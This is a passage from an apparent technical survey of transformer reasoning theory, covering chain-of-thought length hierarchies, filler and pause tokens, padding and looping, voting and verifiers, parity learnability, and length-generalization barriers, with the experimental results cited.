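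These bounds are for the worst case and depend heavily on hard attention. Ordinary attention can average over many positions, so a network can compute parity without any written steps, although training rarely finds such a solution. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of attention allows much shorter chains that networks can learn.

Tomlinson and colleagues restrict the flow of information instead. In their model, if the text is split at any point, the later part receives only a summary of the earlier part and a fixed number of individual tokens that attention selects from it. The summary has a fixed number of bits and cannot depend on what comes later. They prove that the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to the input's length for majority, graph connectivity, and deciding whether some two earlier numbers and the last one sum to a multiple of m.

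In their model, by contrast, parity needs no chain at all, because a single bit is enough to summarise the parity of everything before the cut. Majority is hard because the summary would have to include a count, which takes more bits as the input grows. But ordinary attention can compute majority by averaging, and Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers learned it and carried it over to longer strings. A linear bound in either model is therefore weak evidence that real transformers need a linear chain.

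Tomlinson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. The length of its reasoning grew about linearly with the length of the input on their three tasks, and it did much worse with a small token budget. That matches their prediction, but a model may well write more than it needs. Some tasks that are hard in their theory also don't need a chain as long as the input. For example, the chain for following pointers has to grow only with the number of pointers to follow.

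### Slightly more steps add power

Nobody has to simplify attention so drastically to prove that longer chains are useful in general. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

for any ε > 0 and any reasonable function r(n) that is at least n. CoT(r(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with on the order of r(n) written steps, and the symbol means that the set on the left is strictly smaller. Some problems, for example, are solvable with n^1.01 steps but not with any constant multiple of n.

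The proof starts from the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations extend this to transformers, but the overhead in each direction is so large that they show only that r(n)⁹ steps can solve more problems than r(n) steps. Le and colleagues close most of this gap with padding, an old technique that makes an input artificially longer.

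Suppose transformers can solve no more problems with n² steps than with n, where n is the input length. Take any problem solvable in n³ steps, and add blank symbols to each input until its length is about N = n^1.5. In terms of the new length, n³ steps are about N², so by the assumption some transformer solves the padded problem in about N steps. A transformer given the original input can write the blanks itself and then run that solution, using about n^1.5 steps for each. The total is well below n², so transformers can solve no more problems with n³ steps than with n², and therefore no more than with n.

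Repeating the argument extends this to n⁵ steps and then to n⁹, which contradicts the separation that already follows from the simulations. The same reasoning works for any ε, but a smaller ε requires more repetitions. Most of the paper's technical work is in making a transformer write the blanks and ignore them at the right times.

The theorem relies on no unproved conjecture, but it still assumes saturated attention, logarithmic precision and generalised layer normalisation. It also allows position encodings that contain numbers computed from the input length. It doesn't identify a natural problem that needs the extra steps. For an input of a million tokens, n^1.01 is about 15 percent more than n, but the theorem holds only up to constant factors, so it doesn't show that 15 percent more tokens would help at that length.

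Le and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for chains shorter than the input, but padding does not work there. They also leave open whether a logarithmic factor of extra steps adds power. This is hard to settle because each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the known simulations on a Turing machine take quadratic time.

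## Added computation that runs in parallel: filler tokens and repeated sampling

A written reasoning step helps a transformer by carrying a result back to the first layer and by adding a position at which to compute. Filler tokens, also called padding or pause tokens, are symbols without content, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. They provide only the extra positions. They are fixed in advance, so the model can process them all at the same time as the question.

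A 30-layer model has only 30 sequential rounds of attention, however many dots follow the question. Information can pass from one dot to the next, but each move also takes it up one layer. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* bases a similar measure on the longest path through a model's computation that avoids readable tokens. The essay *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* (2025) compares filler to making the layers bigger and a chain of thought to adding layers.

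### Why filler stays within TC0

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains that the usual circuit argument still applies. Adding n³ dots to an input of n tokens gives the circuit for n + n³ tokens. This circuit has more gates, but its depth is the same and its size is still polynomial in n. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no polynomial number of dots lets a fixed-depth transformer solve S5 at every length.

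Filler can still help with problems that involve many independent checks. One example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero (here, modulo 10). A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs. One layer can assign a filler dot to each pair and add the two numbers. The next layer can search at every dot in parallel for a third number that completes the sum, because no search depends on another. The answer token then checks whether any search succeeded.

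*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with padding can solve every problem in TC0. Logicians had shown in 1990 that TC0 contains exactly the problems that formulas can express using the phrases "for some position", "for every position" and "for most pairs of positions". On an input with n positions, a formula with k variables has n^k possible assignments of positions to variables, and the construction gives each assignment its own padding token.

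Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula, starting from the inside. To evaluate "for some i", a token attends to the n tokens whose assignments match its own except possibly in i. This gives the average c/n, where c is the number of those tokens at which the inner formula is true. The statement holds if the average exceeds 1/(2n). The threshold is (2n − 1)/(2n) for "for every i" and 1/2 for "most pairs". With three variables and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the construction needs a billion padding tokens.

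Padding also makes up for a decoder's inability to attend to later positions. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a decoder can simulate an ℓ-layer encoder by using ℓn padding tokens, arranged in ℓ blocks that each represent the whole input at one layer. A padded 13-layer decoder should therefore be able to compose 64 functions, as the 13-layer encoder does, whereas a narrow decoder without padding needs 65 layers on long enough prompts.

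### Padding combined with repeated layers

If padding adds width and looping adds depth, a transformer with both should resemble a circuit that can grow in width and depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that with polynomial padding and on the order of logᵈ n loops, for d ≥ 1, transformers solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth logᵈ n.

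In their proof, padded layers translate the input into an instance of a complete problem, computing every symbol of the translation in parallel, and looped layers then solve that instance. For d = 1 they begin with graph connectivity, which a looped transformer was already known to solve in logarithmic depth. Every problem in NL translates into connectivity, so one construction solves them all. They then use this construction to translate problems in TCᵈ into the evaluation of circuits of depth logᵈ n.

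| Added at test time | What it allows | Solves S5? | Evaluates any circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial padding | TC0 | Only if TC0 = NC1 | Only if TC0 = P |
| Polynomial padding and about log n loops | TC1 | Yes | Only if TC1 = P |
| Polynomial padding and logᵈ n loops, for any fixed d | NC | Yes | Only if NC = P |
| Polynomially many written steps | P | Yes | Yes |

These results use saturated attention, but Svete and colleagues show that softmax attention gives the same classes if the designer can adjust it to the input length. With a constant number of bits per number, padded transformers with logᵈ n loops solve the problems in ACᵈ (the class for circuits of the same size and depth without threshold gates), even when their vectors have polynomially many entries. Each vector needs at least on the order of log n bits for the model to tell positions apart.

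### Where filler provably adds power

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that padded transformers can compute functions that unpadded ones cannot when precision is constant and vectors grow with log n. Circuits of some fixed polynomial size, such as n⁵, can simulate the unpadded transformers. But for any given power of n, AC0 contains functions that need larger constant-depth circuits, and transformers with polynomial padding can compute every function in AC0.

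This proof allows a separately designed transformer for each input length. If one simple program must generate all the transformers, London and Kanade prove a gap only when the number of layers is fixed and the number of pause tokens grows faster than any polynomial.

Nobody has proved that padding helps transformers with logarithmic precision. A circuit that simulates attention between all pairs of tokens already has about n² wires, while the known lower bounds for threshold circuits are only slightly above n. Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded transformers with vectors of about log n bits miss part of TC0, unless circuits of some fixed polynomial size are enough for the whole class. Researchers also don't know how little padding a given problem needs.

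### Training small networks to use filler

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, using lists whose entries were triples of digits. On lists of 12, the network was right 100 percent of the time with filler tokens and 66 percent of the time without them. The 66 percent is close to chance, even though the network without filler trained for five times as many passes over the data. On lists of six, the network could learn the task with or without filler.

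In a second task, the input was scrambled by a rule that appeared only at the end, and the network had to undo the scrambling and count the pairs that sum to zero. The best of five runs scored 93.6 percent with filler, 78.7 percent without, and 95.1 percent with written steps. The network can't start counting pairs until the rule appears, so the filler gives it positions where it can apply the rule to the whole input.

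The network needed training examples that showed how to split the work. In the 3SUM training set that worked, half of the examples had a chain of thought listing the sum of every pair, and the other half had dots in its place. When all the training examples had dots, accuracy stayed at about 71 percent on lists of 14, no better than without filler. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't help either. In eight of nine runs, what the network learned from these chains didn't transfer to problems with dots, and the ninth network needed few of the dots.

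Pfau and colleagues read the gap on 3SUM as evidence that filler adds expressive power within TC0. But they also cite a rough estimate that networks with 10 million parameters could, with suitable weights, solve the problem for lists of up to 10,000 numbers. They think this estimate far overstates what training can find. If they are right, the failure on lists of 12 numbers may be mainly because training missed a solution that exists, and filler may have made that solution easier to find.

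London and Kanade's experiment on parity has the same ambiguity. A two-layer decoder fell to chance by 100 bits without pause tokens and did much better with them. Removing the restriction on attending to later positions also helped a lot, so part of the benefit of pause tokens came from adding positions that could attend to the whole string. The intermediate labels also differed. Networks without pause tokens received running parities, while networks with them received the results of comparing the total number of ones with each possible threshold. None of the networks learned the task from final answers alone.

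### Filler in large language models

Tests in 2023 found no benefit from filler in commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but many later models do benefit, without any special training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro from 46 to 60 percent on questions with two steps and from 18 to 34 percent on those with three. (Users cannot switch off this model's reasoning, so a few answers may have involved hidden written steps.)

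All the models in that test stayed at or near chance on four-step questions. According to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* (Subramani, 2026), the newer GPT-6 Astra, which repeats its layers, immediately answers some questions with four or five steps.

These gains seem odd because looking up one fact after another is serial, while filler tokens add parallel computation. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) offers an explanation based on the models' internal states. In one task, a model learns that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, among other equations, and must work out 3da − 79. The intermediate values are 51, 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent.

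Brauer and colleagues decoded the intermediate values from each layer of DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the values appeared one after another in successively higher layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So the dots seem to have added parallel computation to the ordinary forward pass without lengthening its chain of steps. Four operations take only a few of the model's dozens of layers, and the extra computation may make each operation more reliable.

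To test whether the answer depended on the dots, the researchers replaced the model's stored states at those positions with states from a similar question. This changed the answer in about 35 percent of cases, which shows that the states matter, but it produced the other question's answer in only 6 percent. The swap therefore corrupted the calculation far more often than it redirected it.

Filler can improve accuracy even when the model doesn't use the extra positions to work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found that filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the type of filler. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, Qwen3-235B still did better with filler than without it on multiplication with no worked examples.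 The filler positions had no access to the numbers being multiplied, so the filler must have helped some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

### Voting and checking

Repeated sampling runs the whole model many times and chooses among the answers. Majority voting takes the most common answer, while best-of-N takes the one a checker rates highest. No sample uses another's results, so repeated sampling too adds only parallel computation.

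Suppose a list of permutations is so long that each immediate answer is a random guess among the 120 possibilities. Every permutation is then equally likely to win the vote, and accuracy stays at 1/120 whether there are ten samples or ten million. (A fixed-depth model could reach 1/60. Each permutation takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, so counting the odd ones rules out half of the possible results. Voting cannot choose among the remaining 60.)

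With a perfect checker, the chance that at least one of N samples is right is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is the chance for a single sample. For p = 1/120, this is 63 percent with 120 samples and 95 percent with 358. But the checker is doing all the work. Anyone who had it could ignore the model and try all 120 answers at once. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no constant-depth checker of bare answers can exist for S5, because it would yield a constant-depth solver.

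Checking is much easier if the sample includes every running result. Each step is one entry in the composition table, so a circuit can check all the steps in parallel and combine the results with a single AND gate, which puts the checker in AC0. The difficulty is now guessing the whole trace, which has probability p = 120^(−T) for T steps. That is about one in 207 million for four steps and one in 6 × 10²⁰ for ten. At a billion samples per second, an even chance of finding the ten-step trace would take about 14,000 years.

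Constant-depth circuits can check a complete record of the computation for any problem in P, because each step of a sequential computer changes only a few symbols. Sometimes a much shorter record is enough. To check a path through a graph, a circuit only has to confirm that each arrow exists. A proposed solution to a system of linear equations can be checked by substitution, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. Solving such systems is beyond TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1.

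Sampling is more useful when the model writes out its steps in each sample. The model discussed earlier completes 400 steps without a mistake only about 1.8 percent of the time, but 200 traces have a 97 percent chance of including at least one flawless trace, which a checker for single steps can identify. A plain vote can also work. If each mistake leads to a random wrong permutation, the right answer appears on about 2.6 percent of runs, since some mistakes cancel out, and each wrong answer appears on about 0.8 percent. A vote over 2,000 runs would then nearly always pick the right answer. However, real models often repeat the same mistake, in which case the vote may pick a wrong answer.

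### Evaluators trained on easy problems

Most problems have no perfect checker, but a model may be able to learn to check solutions from easy cases. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the study of competition mathematics with answers only for the lower three difficulty levels. They trained evaluators on the easy problems to score the steps of written solutions, then used them on problems of all five levels. When an evaluator chose among 1,024 samples per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5 percent of 500 test problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained further with an evaluator's scores as the reward solved 34.0 percent with a single answer per problem. Both figures include the easier problems, so they overstate performance on the hard ones.

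The S5 trace suggests why this can work. A checker that learns the composition table from short lists can check every step of a long one, because the individual steps are no harder. The approach is less reliable in mathematics, where a hard problem may depend on an idea that never comes up in the easy ones, and an evaluator trained on easy problems may not recognise it.

An evaluator's mistakes also matter more as correct solutions become rarer. If one sample in 10,000 is correct, and the evaluator accepts every correct solution and one in 1,000 wrong ones, only about 9 percent of the accepted solutions are correct. Drawing more samples does not change that proportion.

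### The serial scaling hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that for many important problems, more parallel computation cannot make up for too few sequential steps. They conclude that progress in machine learning will need models and hardware that can do more serial computation. Their examples of such problems include simulating physical systems, where one collision affects all later ones, and planning, where each decision depends on the outcome of the last.

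The strongest argument for the hypothesis is that parallel guessing scales badly. Each step added to a trace multiplies the number of samples needed by 120, while a model that writes its steps needs one more token. The success of reasoning models, as in Lee's room-swapping tests, is also consistent with the hypothesis, since their written steps are a form of serial computation.

The theory rests on unproved separations, such as NC ≠ P, and covers only exact answers in the worst case. A model that only has to predict roughly where a typical system ends up may not need to follow every collision. A task can also look serial without needing many sequential steps, as the pairing method shows for S5, so a modest increase in depth might be enough for many practical problems.

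The gains from filler tokens and the failures Lee found on lists of just two permutations also suggest that models sometimes lack something other than serial computation. These cases are consistent with the hypothesis, under which serial steps are necessary for some problems but need not be sufficient. But this makes the hypothesis hard to test on language models, because when a model's immediate answer is wrong, the cause could be too few layers, too little room for parallel computation, or a failure to learn the task in training.

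## Parity: what can be expressed and what can be learned

Two layers are enough for a transformer to compute parity, which means deciding whether the number of ones in a string is odd, for strings of any length, as long as its numerical precision grows slowly with the length. But training rarely finds weights that do this. Although two restricted kinds of transformer cannot compute parity on long inputs, the main obstacle for ordinary ones is learning, not the lack of depth that people often cite.

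### Two kinds of transformer that cannot compute parity

The first kind of transformer stores each number in a constant number of bits. Li and colleagues prove that such a transformer, with a fixed number of layers and rounding after every addition, can compute only what AC0 circuits can. Merrick Furst and colleagues proved in 1984 that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, so these transformers cannot either.

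Rounding prevents the network from counting. If the largest available number is 7, a running total reaches 7 after seven ones and stays there after the eighth, so it no longer shows whether the count is odd. Choosing the numbers more cleverly doesn't help, because adding the same amount to two values and rounding can make them equal but cannot reverse their order. A parity counter has to turn "even" into "odd" and "odd" into "even" at every 1, which reverses the order of the two values that represent them. Li and colleagues show that any process that preserves order in this way needs no counter, and that AC0 circuits can therefore simulate it. The limit remains even if the network writes on the order of log n reasoning steps.

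This limit, too, may matter only for extremely long inputs. A tree of two-bit parities covers a million bits in 20 levels, and each two-bit parity takes three levels of NOT, AND and OR gates, so a circuit with 60 levels can compute the parity of a million bits. The circuits that simulate a 30-layer transformer are deeper than that, so the theorem doesn't show that a 30-layer model must fail on a string of that length.

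The second kind uses hard attention, where each head attends to a single position. Hahn (2019) proves in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no such transformer can compute parity for all input lengths, whatever its precision. The proof fixes a few input bits so that the heads attend to them. Amiri and colleagues later extended this method to written steps.

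### A two-layer solution

Ordinary attention can average over the whole string, which makes counting possible. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, use this to build a transformer that computes parity with two layers and vectors of nine numbers. An extra token at position 0 collects the answer. If n is the number of tokens, including the extra one, and k is the number of ones, the network works as follows:

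1. The first attention layer averages the bits, which gives k/n.
2. At each position i, the feed-forward stage compares k/n with i/n, which comes from the position encoding, and marks the position where they are equal.
3. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another attends more to even ones. The difference between what they find shows whether the marked position is odd.

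The string 01101 has three ones, so the network marks position 3 and outputs "odd". It has to distinguish k/n from (k + 1)/n, which takes more bits as n grows, so the construction is consistent with the limit for constant precision.

The network is always right, but its confidence shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. When n is even, the final score is 2 tanh(c)/n² if the number of ones is odd and −2 tanh(c)/n² if it is even, where c sets how much extra weight the two heads give their positions. With c = 1, the network assigns a probability of 0.511 to 01101 having an odd number of ones. For a string of 999 bits with an odd number of ones, that probability is about 0.5000004.

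Layer normalization can fix this. It divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so it can magnify a tiny score to any size, although real implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which limits the magnification. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but the transformers they trained did not learn parity.

### Counting the bits that matter

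The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own. At 011, parity has sensitivity 3 because flipping any bit changes it. Majority has sensitivity 2 because flipping either 1 changes it, but flipping the 0 doesn't. The function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1 because no other bit affects it. A function's average sensitivity is its mean sensitivity over all strings of a given length.

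For functions whose outputs can be any number from −1 to 1, the definition becomes

as(f) = the average over all x of ¼ Σᵢ (f(x) − f(xⁱ))²,

where xⁱ is x with bit i flipped. If the outputs are only −1 and 1, each flip that changes the answer adds exactly 1 to the sum.

| Function | Average sensitivity with 3 bits | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | n |
| Majority | 1.5 | √n |
| First bit | 1 | Constant |
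| Mean of the bits, written as −1 and 1 | 1/3 | 1/n |

Parity is as sensitive to single-bit flips as a function can be, because flipping any bit changes it. In a 101-bit input, only about 8 of the bits, on average over all inputs, would change the majority if flipped individually.

### Steep and isolated solutions

High sensitivity is hard for attention because an average over n positions moves by only about 1/n when one bit changes. The network has to magnify that small difference to change its answer, using large weights or layer normalization. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that, for parity, the combined magnification must grow with the length of the string. The bound does not require this growth on average for majority or the first bit.

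A network that magnifies small differences between inputs also magnifies small errors in its own weights. Hahn and Rofin measure this with sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a small random change to all the weights. They prove that for a network with outputs of −1 and 1, however small the change to the weights, the sharpness on long enough strings is at least about

as(f)/n.

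For parity, this bound is 1, which is the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. So on long strings, even a tiny error in the weights of an otherwise perfect solution makes it about as inaccurate as that network. For majority, the bound shrinks towards zero as strings get longer.

Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. Weights that compute parity are at the bottom of a very narrow pit in the loss, and the loss around the pit gives little indication that it exists. The narrowness can also explain why networks that succeed on short strings fail on long ones. Even if some exact setting of the weights works at every length, a network whose weights differ from it very slightly will fail on long enough strings.

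Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for the other three functions it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In runs that learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. They also trained networks on some of the outputs of random functions of ten bits. The networks learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones, so training seems to favour insensitive functions when more than one function fits the data.

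The theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the path training takes, so it doesn't prove that training must fail. It also covers only encoders in the limit of long strings. Some networks learn parity at moderate lengths, especially when the training data includes the correct running parity at every position, as in the experiments on finite-state processes described earlier.

### Writing the running parity

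A model that writes the running parity after each bit never has to compute a sensitive function. For the string 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new token depends on just two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit, so the sensitivity of each step is 2 regardless of the string's length.

Hahn and Rofin show that the same holds for any finite-state process, with a constant that depends on the process. They also trained a network to write running parities. Sharpness stayed low and hardly increased up to a length of about 300.

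A fixed-depth transformer can express parity without written steps, which only make it easier to learn. For S5, if TC0 and NC1 differ, the transformer needs the extra serial computation that written steps provide. An improvement from chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a task requires more serial depth than the model has.

### Finding a hidden set of bits

Most proofs about learning parity concern a harder version, in which the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, so the learner has to find out which bits affect the answer. If 32 of 64 bits do, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets.

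The examples contain enough information to identify the correct subset. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can solve the equations with a number of examples proportional to the number of bits. But gradient descent uses the data only through the gradient, which measures how the average loss responds to small changes in the weights. Any two different subset parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so every wrong subset predicts no better than guessing. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct. With 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates, it typically varies by about a billionth of the upper bound on its size, and a little numerical noise hides the difference.

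*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that labelled intermediate steps remove this difficulty for a simple recurrent network. The network learns the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of those results, and so on up a tree. With labels for every step, the number of updates it needs grows only polynomially with the number of bits, rather than exponentially as it does without them. The exponential result holds for gradient descent on the full data, but Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues have shown that training on small random batches can learn parities from specially designed starting weights.

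Wies and colleagues extend the positive result to every problem in P by treating each gate of a circuit as a labelled step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems cannot be learned in polynomial time from final answers alone. In an experiment, a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, failed to learn 32-bit subset parity in more than two million training steps without intermediate labels, but learned it easily with them.

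*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer. The transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if the training data includes the correct intermediate results and the network reads those instead of its own. The update requires somewhat more than d² examples for d input bits.

The labels make the search small because, to learn one step, the network only has to find which two earlier bits produce the labelled result. 64 bits form only 2,016 pairs. The right pair matches the label on every example, while a wrong pair matches only about half the time. This difference is large enough to appear in the first gradient.

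However, the proof assumes that much of the solution is built into the network, which has to learn only which positions to attend to. Attention depends only on position, the feed-forward stage already computes the parity of two bits, and the order of the steps is fixed in advance.

Kim and Suzuki also study training in which the network reads its own intermediate results. Early mistakes then spoil all the later steps, so Kim and Suzuki add a check that blanks out a level of the tree when the level below gives uninformative results. With this check, the network learns one level per update, so a subset of 32 bits takes five updates. They describe this as learning without "teacher forcing", but the loss compares every intermediate result with its correct value, so the guarantee still depends on labelled steps.

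The experiments used 64-bit strings and 100,000 examples. With 32 relevant bits, a network trained only on final answers did no better than chance, and extra layers didn't help. Training on labelled steps without correct inputs or checks improved some intermediate results but never the final answer. When either was added, the network solved the task.

### The globality barrier

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a general measure of what transformers can learn from scratch, called the globality degree. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, provide a noticeable amount of information about the answer. "Noticeable" means at least 1 divided by some fixed power of the input length.

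If a parity depends on k of n bits, and k is at most n/2, its globality degree is k. Any k − 1 of those k bits give no information about the answer, because the remaining one can still flip it. Writing out the running parity after each bit lowers the degree to 2.

Another example is a version of the ring problem from the theory of parallel computation. The network is given 2n vertices, arranged in one ring or two, and has to decide whether two of them are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 updates once n reached 7. When the path is written out vertex by vertex, the degree falls to 3, and a transformer learned the task easily.

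Abbe and colleagues conjecture much more than they prove:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance exactly when the globality degree stays constant | Conjectured |
| A transformer cannot efficiently learn to beat chance on a variant with one ring or three | Proved for random starting weights and gradient descent with limited precision |
| Written steps without labels don't help on that variant | Proved under similar conditions |
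| Written steps without labels never overcome a growing globality degree | Conjectured |

For subset parity, earlier work proved that standard networks cannot learn the task efficiently when the smaller of k and n − k grows with n, again under assumptions about training. This result doesn't cover full parity, where n − k is zero. The globality barrier doesn't apply to full parity either, because the count of ones alone determines the answer. Taken literally, the conjecture predicts that transformers can efficiently learn to do at least slightly better than chance on full parity. The training failures don't refute this, because the prediction allows any polynomial amount of training, but sensitivity explains them better.

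The negative results on unlabelled steps concern networks that start from random weights. A language model already trained on many worked solutions, however, may write useful steps before it is rewarded for them.

Training on labelled steps doesn't guarantee success on longer problems. Abbe and colleagues had more success by hiding all but the latest intermediate result from the network, which learned parity on strings of up to 30 bits and then handled strings of 50 to 55 bits. The method required random spaces between the bits.

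### An error bound for full parity

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) returns to the version of parity that depends on every bit. It bounds the error on new strings of the same length after training on a limited sample. The bound is tighter when the learned weights are small and the loss around them is flat.

They first build a transformer by hand for a given function and calculate how large its weights are and how sharply the loss rises around them. They then assume that training finds a solution that fits the sample and is at least as good on both counts. For a parity of D bits, the measure of sharpness grows roughly as D³. With written steps, D is 2 at every step, and the bound on the final error is the bound for one step multiplied by the number of steps. Without them, D is the length of the string and appears in an exponent. Lintilhac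 and Shaikh conclude that their bound grows linearly with length in the first case and exponentially in the second. (This leaves aside some terms that also depend on length in both cases.)

Comparing two upper bounds can't prove that training without steps does worse, because the true error might be far below the larger bound. The assumption about training is also strong, although it held in small experiments. On functions that combined parities of up to five bits, by the researchers' measure, the learned networks had weights about a hundred times smaller than the hand-built ones, and the loss around them was flatter by a similar factor. The purely theoretical version of the bound is very loose. In one favourable example, it needs about two billion training examples to be useful, while a version that relies partly on measurements needs 8,192.

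### Written steps on other formal tasks

The effect on learning is not specific to parity. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer transformers on made-up facts about 1,000 entities, such as their heights or how they are related. Training included every single fact, but questions that combined several facts covered only 90 percent of the entities. The researchers then asked such questions about the other 10 percent. These were the results after up to 200,000 training steps:

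| Task | Accuracy with written steps | Accuracy with the final answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the highest or lowest of three entities | 96% | 91% |
| Sorting three entities | 92% | 18% |
| Sorting four entities | 83% | 4% |
| Following two relations in a row | 100% | 0% |
| Finding the one entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

Every network scored 100 percent on questions about entities from the training questions. Pengmei and colleagues read the result on relations as a sign that written steps let the network express more, but it more likely means that training on final answers led to weights that worked only for familiar entities, because two lookups don't need more than 12 layers. The test used new entities rather than longer problems, so it doesn't show whether written steps help a network go from easy problems to hard ones.

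Accuracy on new entities rose along an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of training steps:

accuracy = L / (1 + e^(−s(log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀))).

Here t is the number of training steps, L is the final accuracy, s is the steepness, and t₀ is the step at which accuracy reaches half of L. For sorting with written steps, t₀ was 86,000 for three entities and 200,000 for five. With 3.5 times as many combined questions in the training data, t₀ fell to 55,000 for three entities and 118,000 for five.

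Partway through training, the networks often gave the right answer after writing wrong steps. This mismatch disappeared with further training, though more slowly on harder tasks. Correct steps didn't always lead to the right answer either. In the task with two conditions, the network wrote correct intermediate steps 93 percent of the time for new entities, but almost never found the one entity that appeared in both lists.

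## Proofs about training on short chains of reasoning and testing on long ones

A fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps can solve any problem in P, given suitable weights. Training on short chains of reasoning has to find weights that also work on long ones. When a model composes a list of permutations from S5, each composition is no harder in a long list than in a short one, but the next entry and the model's latest result get harder to find as the text grows.

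Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that this difficulty can cancel the benefit of written steps. If a transformer has a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, chains of thought that keep working at any length beyond the training data can solve only problems in TC0. Transformers that answer immediately are limited to the same class.

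### A barrier for chains that generalize

The theorem concerns an idealised learner, not gradient descent. For each length n, the learner is given every correct chain of at most n tokens, including the prompt. It picks a transformer that predicts every next token in those chains correctly. If several do, it favours a simple one, in which position matters only through the distance between nearby tokens. A problem counts as learnable if its chains can be written in some way that makes the chosen transformer correct on longer chains too, up to a test length f(n), once n is large enough. With f(n) = 2n, a learner trained on chains of up to 500 tokens has to be right on chains of up to 1,000.

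Kraus and colleagues take this learner from an earlier theory, under which it succeeds on any task that has a program in C-RASP, the language of nested counts from the theorem about blocks of letters. (The programs can also refer to nearby positions and to regular patterns, such as every third position.)

To show that such programs stay within TC0, the proof splits the work between two people. Alice holds the prompt and Bob writes the chain. Bob needs only the prompt's last few tokens and a fixed number of counts, such as how many ones it contains, so Alice sends him those. If she sends three counts for a prompt of n = 1,000 tokens, there are about n³, or a billion, possible messages. Her message determines every token Bob writes, including the answer, so a circuit can skip the chain. It computes the counts with threshold gates and looks up the answer in a table with one row per message.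 The table has polynomially many rows and the circuit has constant depth, however long the chain would have been.

The table can differ for each prompt length, so the consequence for S5 depends on the non-uniform version of the TC0 ≠ NC1 conjecture, which allows a different circuit for each input length. The limit on copying can be proved without a conjecture, because a message of about 30 bits cannot encode a random string of 1,000 bits. Chains of this kind therefore cannot reproduce arbitrary strings.

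For a problem outside TC0, the theorem shows that some choice of f(n) makes the learner fail at infinitely many n, but it doesn't specify the length at which transfer fails. Because this f(n) may grow extremely fast, the theorem is compatible with success at twice or even a hundred times the training length.

### Signposts and records of changes

Two kinds of search cause the trouble. One is finding the right place to continue when copying a repetitive text. A model can search the source for the last few tokens it has written, but if they occur several times, it can't determine which occurrence to continue from. The other is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Attention can gather every record about a memory cell, but it has no reliable way to pick out the most recent one at any distance. Merrill and Sabharwal's method of comparing averages needs more precision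 as the list grows, and the idealised learner has only a fixed amount.

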